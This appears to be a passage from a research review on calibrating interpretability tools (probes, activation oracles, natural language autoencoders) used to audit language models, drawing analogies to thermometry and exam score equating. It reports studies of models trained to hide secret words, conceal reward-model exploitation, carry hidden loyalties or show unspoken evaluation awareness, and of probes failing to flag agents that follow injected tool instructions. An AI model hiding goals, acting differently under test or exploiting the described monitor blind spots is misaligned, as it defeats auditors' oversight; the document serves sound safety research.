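Even with enough examples, an alarm may not be useful. One of Gao's probes predicts whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC for individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. AUROC reflects the whole range of scores, whereas a strict alarm depends only on the highest ones. The threshold also had to be especially high because the agent made up to ten attempts at each task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against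 the 5%.

Gao's study tested one 7-billion-parameter model with few positive cases and does not conclude that probes fail in general. On a dataset of high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting.

Gao kept the model fixed throughout, but on the agent tasks, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on new tasks. A threshold therefore needs checking when the inputs change as well as when the model does.

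### Do probes trained on the base model last longest?

Developers usually train several released models from one base model, so they could save work by training a probe on the base model and reusing it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried this with four base models. Each had two successors: an instruction-tuned version, and a "distilled" one that had learned from reasoning text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. (Moving a probe to a different model altogether, as Alpman (2026) does in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, is a separate problem.)

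The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, but the AUROC of the unchanged probes moved by only −0.011 to +0.027. Such a rotation can have little effect because a linear probe uses only the part of an activation that lies along its weights. If a rotation by θ were the only change, and both classes formed round clouds of equal size, the probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the score.

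The false alarm rate changed more. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Changing the prompts also had a large effect. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Tsatsos concludes that these probes can be reused but that their thresholds need recalibrating for each new dataset.

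An anonymous paper submitted for review in October 2026 makes the stronger claim in its title that probes trained on the base model best withstand later training. Shire and Kim describe it as a study of probes transferred between training stages of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Rankings held up, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms drifted, more so with updates to the base model than with later updates. So the advantage of base-trained probes seems to be in ranking, and the developer would still have to set a threshold for each release.

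There is other evidence that the first round of fine-tuning is the most disruptive. In Shire and Kim's measurements on OLMo 2, this round multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.9, while the next two stages each changed it by about 5%. The prompt format also changed at the first step, which may explain some of the increase. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports its largest change in probe accuracy at the same step in the same model, but accuracy rose from 79% to 95%.

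Oddly, Tsatsos's probes kept working after distillation on 800,000 examples, while many of Duan's got worse after a small adapter was added. The difference may be partly due to what the probes were trained to detect. Tsatsos trained the probes on a set of prompts called XSTest, and Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were the stable ones.

Token position may also matter. Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) fits this explanation, although it studied how models represent who wrote a text, which is not a safety property. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss on the text itself, but post-training reorganized the activations at the position where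 the model forms its answer.

Shire and Kim also repeated some of their tests using only the last token position. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the failure changed from too many alarms to too few. They also reselected the layer for this test, so the token position may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that one cannot predict even the direction of the error from the update alone.

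### Retraining a decoder can blind it

New probes trained on an updated model usually recover what the old ones lost. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that retraining activation oracles, the decoders that answer questions about an activation, can make them worse at answering the questions an auditor wants answered.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) while giving hints about it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies, and asked each oracle to name the secret word. In the condition with the clearest effect, the success rates were:

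| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Training the oracle on any of the fine-tuned copies lowered its score by 23 percentage points, and training it on a copy with the same secret lowered it by a further 36. The blind spot is specific to the oracle and the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability but could still report "moon". An oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse.

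A simple probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle. Removing the oracle's own training from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right answer more than removing it from any other range. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle's training interferes with turning the concept into words, though they have not identified the exact computation.

A possible reason is that the secret was in practically every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one right answer from another. The effect would be like taring a kitchen scale with an object still on the pan, so that the display shows zero even though the object's weight is still there.

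The study covers one model, five words and one kind of fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned models had learned to refuse questions about the secret instead of giving hints, all the oracles did worse and differed little from one another. But an auditor with a newly fine-tuned model would naturally train a new oracle on it, and in this study the old oracle worked better. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model.

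Little systematic research has tested how well natural language autoencoders carry over between fine-tuned versions of a model. A developer could run an old autoencoder on the new model's activations and, without needing labels, check whether its reconstruction score falls. A fall would be a clear warning, but a steady score would be weaker evidence that the autoencoder still reads correctly, because the score does not measure whether the descriptions are true.

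Retraining an autoencoder might also cause its descriptions to leave out some concepts. If a concept adds the same numbers to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add those numbers itself, even when the description doesn't mention the concept. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

### What would set the recalibration interval

Laboratories often recalibrate balances and voltmeters on a fixed schedule because these instruments drift with age and use. A frozen probe does not age, so when to recalibrate it depends on what has changed since the last calibration. The obvious triggers are changes in the model's weights, the prompt format or the kind of text users send.

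The amount of training doesn't reliably predict how soon a check is needed. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a safety dataset for 25, 100 and 400 steps. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 21 times the intended level after 25 steps and 10 times after 100. With a general instruction dataset, it peaked at 1.6 times. They trained each version only once, so chance may partly explain why the rate was higher after 25 steps than after 100, but a developer can't assume that a short fine-tune is harmless. Duan's evidence supports a spot check after compression and a full check after any fine-tune, starting with the most fragile targets.

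The interval also depends on how strict the alarm is. If scores are normally distributed, an upward shift of 0.36 standard deviations doubles a 5% false-alarm rate, but a shift of 0.27 is enough to double a 1% rate, and 0.21 a 0.1% rate. Shire and Kim's results mostly fit this pattern. Of the 11 cases with large changes at the 1% setting, five stayed within a factor of two at 5%.

When the volt changed, the electrical committee let users wait to recalibrate if the change was small compared with their instrument's uncertainty. A similar rule for probes would require developers to state in advance how much the false-alarm and miss rates may change. They could check the false-alarm rate with stored harmless prompts, but they would need labeled harmful prompts to check the miss rate.

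Recalibration is harder to schedule for decoders than for probes, because resetting a threshold can't make a decoder detect information it misses. After each fine-tune, a developer would have to test both the old decoder and a retrained one on models with known secrets. If only the old decoder finds a secret, retraining has probably made the new one miss it. In an audit of a real model, where the secret is unknown, both decoders could miss it, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

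## What could serve as a reference standard for a model's internal states?

To calibrate a probe or decoder, an auditor needs cases where someone already knows the right answer. Such cases are hard to find for a model's beliefs. The auditor could ask the model, but it might lie, and the question might prompt a thought it had not had before. The auditor could also read the belief from the activations, but that requires a decoder they already trust, so the calibration seems circular.

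### The same circle in early thermometry

Early makers of thermometers had this problem too. They assumed that the liquid in the tube expanded evenly as it warmed, but checking this required a thermometer they already trusted. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, reproduces his comparison of three thermometers (in °C):

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
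|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked those points using melting ice and boiling water. In between, the water thermometer reads up to 24 degrees lower than the mercury one, and nothing in the table shows which is right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "to do with laws". Testing the law that links temperature to expansion requires knowing the temperatures, but they can only be measured through the expansion.

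The French experimentalist Victor Regnault made progress in the nineteenth century without an unquestionable starting point, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains. In Chang's account, Regnault checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another when he varied details such as the kind of glass. This test can rule out a type of thermometer but cannot prove one correct. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. Physicists used crude thermometers to help develop a theory of heat, then used the theory to correct the thermometers.

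Much of the evidence for early temperature standards was agreement between instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, says that each rival standard was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that their main strength was agreement with each other. That agreement was real evidence because timing how long an object takes to cool has little in common with measuring the expansion of air. Agreement between two decoders trained on similar data from the same model is weaker evidence, because the decoders have much more in common.

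Thermometers are calibrated at fixed points such as melting ice and boiling water. The nearest equivalents for a model are cases built so that the correct reading is hardly in doubt, and researchers have several kinds to choose from. But thermometers that agree at the fixed points can disagree widely between them, and an auditor usually cares most about the ambiguous cases, which lie in between.

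### Facts planted in the context

The simplest reference is a fact in the prompt, which the researcher can compare with what the decoder reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Their natural language autoencoders' scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification task where the score went from 83% to 86%.

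Knowing what the prompt says does not establish what the activation contains. If a decoder misses a fact stated in the prompt, the model may not have stored that fact at the layer and token being read. A decoder can also pass the test by recovering words that the auditor could have read in the prompt.

A planted fact is a more convincing reference if it changes what the model does. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one without the formula. The model never mentioned the reward, but the decoder's descriptions did. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. It would therefore be a poor reference material, which has to behave the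 same way in other laboratories.

A model may also not believe a planted statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe two prompts that gave Google's Gemini a false identity. One described it as Qwen, a different AI model. They found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, and they think the prompt really changed its belief. The other came from MASK, a test of honesty, and cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a possible break-in from the president. When they told Gemini to stop role-playing in scenarios like this, it almost always gave its real identity. Planted statements are therefore good references for what a model has read, but less good for what it believes.

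### Secret words, and how sure an oracle is

Models trained to hint at a secret word carry it in their weights. The word never appears in the text, so a decoder can't find it just by recovering the text. The decoder's answer is easy to grade because the secret is a single known word.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used secret-keeping models to test whether an oracle's confidence reflects how often it is right. The study combined 20 secret words with 100 prompts for the secret-keeping model and three questions for the oracle, giving 6,000 samples for each of five confidence methods on each of four oracles. Without activations, an oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

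They measured confidence calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. They also reported the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

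| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word it wrote | 22–43% | 4–26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that it writes | 22–43% | 56–78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability it gives to the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 8–13 | 0.92–0.96 |

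The written confidence score is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 21.7% of the time, a calibration error of 78.3 points. If it had written "22" every time, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but the score still would not have helped anyone pick out the correct answers. Both calibration error and how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones therefore matter.

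Scoring the candidates worked best by a wide margin. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words outside the list of 20, such as "secret" or "password". When the researchers made the oracles choose from the list, the oracles found the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so they had extracted more information from the activations than their written answers showed.

But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. The method also always picks a word from the list, even if the model has a different secret or none. Its confidence is calibrated for models known to hold one of the 20 words and would need to be checked again for any other population. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the agreement method when there is no list, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it.

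The results are less precise than 6,000 samples would suggest, because the samples covered only 20 words and accuracy varied about tenfold between them. If the samples were independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a standard uncertainty of 0.6 percentage points. If the accuracies for individual words had a standard deviation of 25 points, the uncertainty for new words would be 25/√20, or 5.6 points. Adding more words would therefore improve this reference much more than adding more prompts.

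### The same trait, planted in different ways

Model organisms extend the idea from words to behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, covering 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. To check that each model had learned its behavior, they ran it through 50 scenarios and had another model score the responses. The reference value therefore measures what the organism does, and its internal state still has to be inferred.

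An AI investigator then audited each organism 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Five tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained organisms. On organisms trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. A developer who tested the tools on only one kind of organism could easily have misjudged them.

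Some organisms may show their behavior more strongly than others, which could explain part of the difference. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as steering talk about food towards Italian dishes. To control for strength, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the organisms with a given habit showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points. They also made "distilled" copies by training a fresh model from a different family on an organism's outputs.

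An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on the original organisms but only 16.3% on the distilled copies. The rate was 10.8% for the training method that mixed the habit into data from the model's ordinary training, which is probably closest to how a model would acquire a habit by accident.

These organisms are commutable if instruments respond to them as they would to natural cases. Nobody can test this directly, because there are no natural hidden traits of known strength. But if organisms with equally strong habits give such different readings, they cannot all be commutable. A single correction factor would not help, because the order of the training methods varied with the habit, base model and reading tool.

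Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference, at least for the one habit tested. But repeatable readings can still be wrong, as they were with freeze-dried plasma. Szablewski and colleagues used small models of about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Even the direction of the error is uncertain. Narrow training often leaves obvious traces, which should make planted traits easier to read than natural ones, but heavy-handed training seems to damage a model in ways that can hide a trait as well as expose it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalyzed 19 of the organisms from the Lottery study with the logit lens. The lens read the habit better in organisms that had stayed closer to the original model, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and their scores on a general-knowledge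 test.

Wang and colleagues want researchers to check for such damage, including by testing whether the organism's activations still look natural. They do this by subtracting the original model's average activation on ordinary text from the organism's and seeing whether the difference reveals the planted trait. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the trait itself, but only one had fully reported a check of this kind.

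### An organism with a paper trail

In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, auditors examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training history was unusually well documented. Researchers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

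Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on general text that did not include these documents, but its descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could find the motive without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into a large set of features, did not reliably help.

This is good evidence that the decoder can find something an auditor would want to know. But the researchers built the decoder from a copy of the organism, so it started with whatever the organism had learned about the study. It may have drawn on that knowledge instead of getting the information from the activation. A useful control would be a model that behaves the same way but was never trained on the Oxford documents. If the decoder still named the study when given that model's activations, the knowledge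 must have come from the decoder.

### Three ways to raise or lower suspicion

For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known values to compare their readings against, so they changed things that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction.

The decoder detected awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, a higher rate than in real use. In seven of those ten, the model's output contained no expression of suspicion.

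They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

For the remaining check, they steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. To get the vector, they subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. Adding the vector raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.

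These results show a direction but not a scale, and even the direction has another possible explanation. A decoder that only detected exam-like text would pass both the comparison with real use and the realism test, because both change the text. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but it may add the idea of testing to the activations without making the model believe it is being tested. The flagged conversations about designing evaluations show that the idea can be mistaken for the belief. A stricter check would compare many such conversations with disguised tests that never mention testing.

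### A model that marks its own suspicion

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to label each prompt by whether the model believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they hold this belief. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

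| Prompts | Nothing said about testing | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

The sign clearly follows what the model has been told about its situation. But when told nothing, the model gives the sign mostly on exam questions and misses safety tests, which matter more to an auditor. On tasks where the model uses tools, the sign appeared at most 6.3% of the time, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

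The researchers then used the sign to test ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, all built on the original model. They read the activations before the sign appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best Jacobian lens score and 0.63 for the best version of the activation oracles, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are too high because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results.

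Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the tools are not yet reliable detectors of unspoken awareness. But the problem could instead be the sign, as with the thermometers. In one set of prompts, the first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973), so there the sign may reflect wording more than suspicion. We can't tell from these results whether the instrument or the reference is bad, so the sign is not yet a suitable reference for calibrating these tools.

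### Adding a known dose

Chemists have a way to measure a substance when the rest of the sample affects the instrument. They add known amounts of the substance and see how much the reading rises. If the reading is proportional to the total amount,

reading = k × (c + d),

where c is the unknown original amount, d the amount added and k the instrument's sensitivity. Suppose the reading is 10 with nothing added and 15 after adding one unit. Then k is 5, and the sample originally contained two units.

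Steering looks similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a strength of 1 equal to the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer, and mostly used doses of plus or minus 0.1. In three alignment tests where the model had shown some awareness before steering, the readings fell steadily as they increased the negative dose. Could one work backwards from such a curve to estimate how suspicious the model was without steering?

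One of two obstacles is the any-of-50 rule. It counts a transcript as flagged if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the share of flagged transcripts doesn't rise in a straight line with the dose. Suppose the model's own suspicion leads the grader to flag 0.6% of descriptions, and each added dose raises that by 0.6 percentage points. If flags are independent, the share of flagged transcripts is 26% with no added dose, 45% with one and 60% with two. Applying the chemist's formula to the first two readings gives an original amount of 1.34 doses instead of the correct 1. Using the share of flagged descriptions instead of the share of flagged transcripts fixes this.

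The other, harder obstacle is that the method works only if the added substance is the same as the one already there, and Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that a steering vector may not be. Their most effective vector raised the rate of the § sign on harmful requests from 5% to 41%. But when they used the same direction as a probe just before the model began its reasoning, its median AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Steering along this direction made the model behave as if it were being tested, but natural differences along it did not predict when the model would do so. Steering is therefore useful for checking that an instrument responds, but not yet for assigning values.

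Wang and colleagues' work suggests another kind of dose. They average the weights of an organism with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism.

Varying q from 0 to 1 would give a series of models with more and more of the planted trait. The behavior might not grow in proportion to q, so someone would have to measure it at each step. The series would also have any commutability problem that the original organism has.

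### The missing-labels objection

Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers have the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model acts in order to give someone a false belief. They contrast this with deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches this behavior may not catch strategic deception.

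They also explain why the labels are hard to get. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we can guess what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of the two can explain the same action. Fine-tuning a model to hold a particular belief does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the model holds it, using the same methods they would use for any other belief. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are more reliable for today's models, but a detector tested against those labels may only be detecting the written words.

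One reply to the objection is to measure something narrower. The objection is strongest for deception, which involves motives, and weakest for secret words, where the label is a fact about the model's training. Smith and colleagues discuss one version of this reply, a detector that looks only for statements the model believes to be false, and point out that it still requires knowing the model's beliefs. Narrowing therefore helps only if it makes the label depend less on beliefs, and a result for secret words supports claims only about secret words.

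Another reply is to judge tools by their usefulness and stop asking what the model really believes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's interpretability team now measures progress by "empirical feedback on proxy tasks". This is a sensible way to develop tools, but the Lottery result is a problem for using proxy tasks as a source of reference values, since the best tool on one task may not be the best on another.

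Chang's history of thermometry offers the most promising reply, because thermometry also began without trustworthy labels. Smith and colleagues likewise expect that a detector that worked fairly well would help researchers collect more evidence over time. The analogy is limited because a deceptive model might act differently when it suspects a test, whereas ice melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone is studying it. Physicists also had a theory of heat to work with, and no comparable theory relates a model's activations to its beliefs.

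Still, researchers have at least once used an instrument's readings to form a hypothesis and then found separate evidence for it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language.

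Nobody planted the model's language switching on purpose, and the evidence for its cause does not depend on the decoder. Researchers could use a collection of such cases to assess commutability by checking whether their model organisms give similar readings. The training data confirms why the model switched languages, but not what it believed about the user. The behavior appeared in early versions of one model, so the case can serve as a reference only if Anthropic keeps those versions.

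## How can a new instrument be tied to a retired one?

Testing a decoder on models with known secrets can show whether it reads correctly, but not how its readings relate to those of the decoder it replaced. Exam boards face this problem with every new edition of a test. The new questions are always slightly easier or harder than the old ones, yet a score has to mean the same thing in both editions. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that an error in the conversion can affect every candidate's score.

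In the earlier example of the March and November readings, the developer changed the model, decoder, grader and threshold all at once. These changes need different comparisons. A developer can try a new grader or threshold on stored descriptions, and a new decoder on the same activations, as long as the model stays the same. A new model produces new activations, so the old and new decoders no longer have a shared set of activations to read.

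### How exam boards link two tests

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the designs that testing boards use. In a common-group design, the same people take both tests, or the board splits one group at random and gives each half a different test. In a common-item design, different groups take the old and new tests, but both also answer a shared set of questions, called the anchor. Their results on the anchor show how far the groups differ in ability, and the board attributes the rest of the difference in scores to the tests. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, first used an anchor in 1941. By a long-standing rule, an anchor needs at least 20 questions or a fifth of the test's length, and it should resemble the whole test in content and difficulty.

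These designs can be applied to decoders by treating each transcript as a candidate and each decoder, with its grader, as a test. The common-group design suits transcripts better than people because a stored activation stays the same however many decoders read it. People get tired or learn from the first test, so exam boards may have to vary the order.

Equating is the strongest kind of link between two tests, and it lets people use scores from either one interchangeably. Moses lists six requirements for it. Both tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Candidates at any level of ability should have no reason to prefer one test. The conversion must also work in both directions and be the same for every group of candidates. Real tests seldom meet all six requirements perfectly, and the US National Academies reserve the term "equating" for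 tests built to the same blueprint. Two autoencoders built from the same recipe might come close to meeting the requirements, but an autoencoder and a Jacobian lens would not. A weaker link between those two could still be informative.

### Why a line of best fit is not a conversion

Suppose a developer reads many evaluations of one model with an old and a new decoder. The old readings average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the new ones average 30% with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The obvious way to convert is to fit a regression line, which gives the best prediction of the new reading from the old:

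new = 30 + 0.8 × (15/10) × (old − 20).

An old reading of 40% becomes 54%. To convert back, the developer fits the line that predicts old readings from new ones:

old = 20 + 0.8 × (10/15) × (new − 30).

Now 54% becomes 32.8% instead of 40%. Holland traces this asymmetry to work by Francis Galton in 1888. Each regression pulls its prediction towards the average, because an extreme reading is often partly luck. After three decoder replacements, an evaluation two standard deviations above the average would seem to be only about one above it (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02). Safety teams worry most about the evaluations with the highest readings, and these would appear to improve each time the developer changed instruments.

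Boards instead match the averages and standard deviations:

new = 30 + (15/10) × (old − 20).

This formula converts 40% to 60%, and its inverse converts 60% back to 40%. Regression is still better for estimating what the new decoder would have shown for a single lost transcript, but it is the wrong choice for converting a whole series of readings to the new decoder's scale.

Matching requires the two instruments to be equally reliable. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. The old decoder adds random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, so its readings have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, while the new decoder adds none. The two agree on average, but matching would multiply every distance from the average by 0.8 and turn a correct 40% into 36%. Moses gives a version of the formula that corrects for this by multiplying each standard deviation by the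 square root of the instrument's reliability, the share of its variance that is not error. The old decoder's reliability is 64%, and 10 × √0.64 = 8, so the formula correctly leaves 40% unchanged. A developer can estimate part of the error by having a decoder describe the same activations several times.

### One conversion for every group

A conversion can work on average and still be wrong for every kind of transcript. In this invented example, both decoders read the same 1,000 transcripts from one model:

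| Transcripts | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 500 programming tests | 30% | 20% |
| 500 science questions | 10% | 20% |
| All 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

The readings need conversion, even though the bottom row suggests otherwise. If the next set of evaluations is 90% programming tests, the old decoder would give 28% and the new one 20%. The developer would then report a fall of 8 percentage points, although the model had not changed.

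Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, propose measures of how much a conversion varies between groups. Equating formulas produce a result even when two tests are not suitable for equating, and Dorans and Holland, in a passage quoted in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, write that "there is rarely any indication in the data" that anything is wrong. Variation between groups may be the only warning, and a developer who pools all the transcripts before comparing two decoders will miss it.

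### A new grader or threshold

This is the easiest change to bridge, if the developer kept the March descriptions and the old grader's verdict on each one. The model, the transcripts, the sampled tokens and the decoder's wording all stay fixed. The developer runs the new grader over the old descriptions, then applies both thresholds to both sets of verdicts:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
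| Old grader | 12% | 9% |
| New grader | 7% | 5% |

The new grader alone lowers the reading by 5 points and the new threshold alone lowers it by 3, but together they lower it by 7 because some transcripts would lose their flag under either change. The developer can publish 5% beside the original 12% without needing a formula. Because the old grader's verdicts are on file, it would have to run again only if someone wanted to put the November transcripts on the March scale.

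The totals can hide changes in both directions. If the old combination flagged 120 of 1,000 transcripts, the new one flags 50, and 45 are flagged by both, then 75 transcripts lost a flag and 5 gained one. Someone should read those 80 to see what the new grader counts differently.

### A new decoder on the same model

Nobody appears to have published a full bridging study for decoders. These steps adapt the common-group design:

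1. Choose transcripts from every kind of use that the readings will cover, including control conversations from ordinary use and, if possible, cases with known answers.
2. Compute the activations once and give the same ones to both decoders. If the decoders read different layers, save both layers from the same run.
3. Let each decoder describe each activation several times, to measure its random variation.
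4. Have one grader judge all the descriptions in mixed order, with no label to show which decoder wrote them.
5. Compare the decoders within each kind of transcript before pooling anything.

Step 4 keeps the grader fixed, but the comparison may still be unfair. Developers write grading instructions around the phrases that the old decoder tends to produce, so a new decoder could get fewer flags just because it words things differently. Grading a sample from both decoders by hand would reveal this.

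If the comparison gives similar results for every kind of transcript, the developer can publish a conversion. Otherwise, as is probably the case for the Jacobian lens and its successors, the old activations need to be read again with the new decoder.

A developer could also test the conversion between the two decoders while both still work. Cambridge researchers did something similar for exams in *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, which compares 69 equating techniques on 1,000 real tests. They split each test into two artificial tests with some shared questions, and split the candidates into two groups. Because they had the full data, they knew the correct conversion and could measure how close each technique came. The developer would hide half of the paired readings, build a conversion from the rest, and check it against the hidden half.

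### The same method on a new model

When the model changes, a common-group design is no longer possible, because the two models produce different activations from the same text and each decoder suits only its own model. If the November readings are lower, either the decoder or the model could be the cause. An exam board faces the same problem when this year's candidates may be stronger than last year's, and it uses an anchor to solve it.

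For decoders, the anchor has to be something that reads both models in the same way. Suppose a developer uses a score for how suspicious the model's written reasoning sounds. Across a fixed set of evaluations, the results are:

| | Decoder average (SD) | Anchor average (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| New model | 12 (5) | 30 (20) |

A reading of 30 on the old decoder is one standard deviation above its average, which corresponds to an anchor score of 60. On the new model, an anchor score of 60 is one and a half standard deviations above the average, so the equivalent reading on the new decoder is 12 + 1.5 × 5 = 19.5. Matching the two decoders directly would give 17, because this method assumes the models are equally suspicious and attributes the whole difference in readings to the decoder.

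The answer depends on the quality of the anchor. The method assumes that decoder and anchor are related in the same way in both models. Moses states that an exam board cannot observe whether the equivalent assumption holds, since neither group of examinees takes the other's test. Written reasoning is a doubtful anchor for evaluation awareness, because training can change how much a model writes about whether it is being evaluated without changing that awareness. Planting the same secret words in both models would give an anchor with known answers, but it would link only the decoders' readings of secret words. Whichever anchor the developer chooses, someone has to apply it to the old model while that model is still available.

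### Carrying a probe to another model

Probes offer a more direct route, because a probe is a simple rule that researchers can try to restate in the new model's terms. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do this by describing each activation through its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed texts. A sailor can give a ship's position by its bearings from known lighthouses in much the same way, and the description works on any chart that shows those lighthouses. The angle between activations u and v is

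angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

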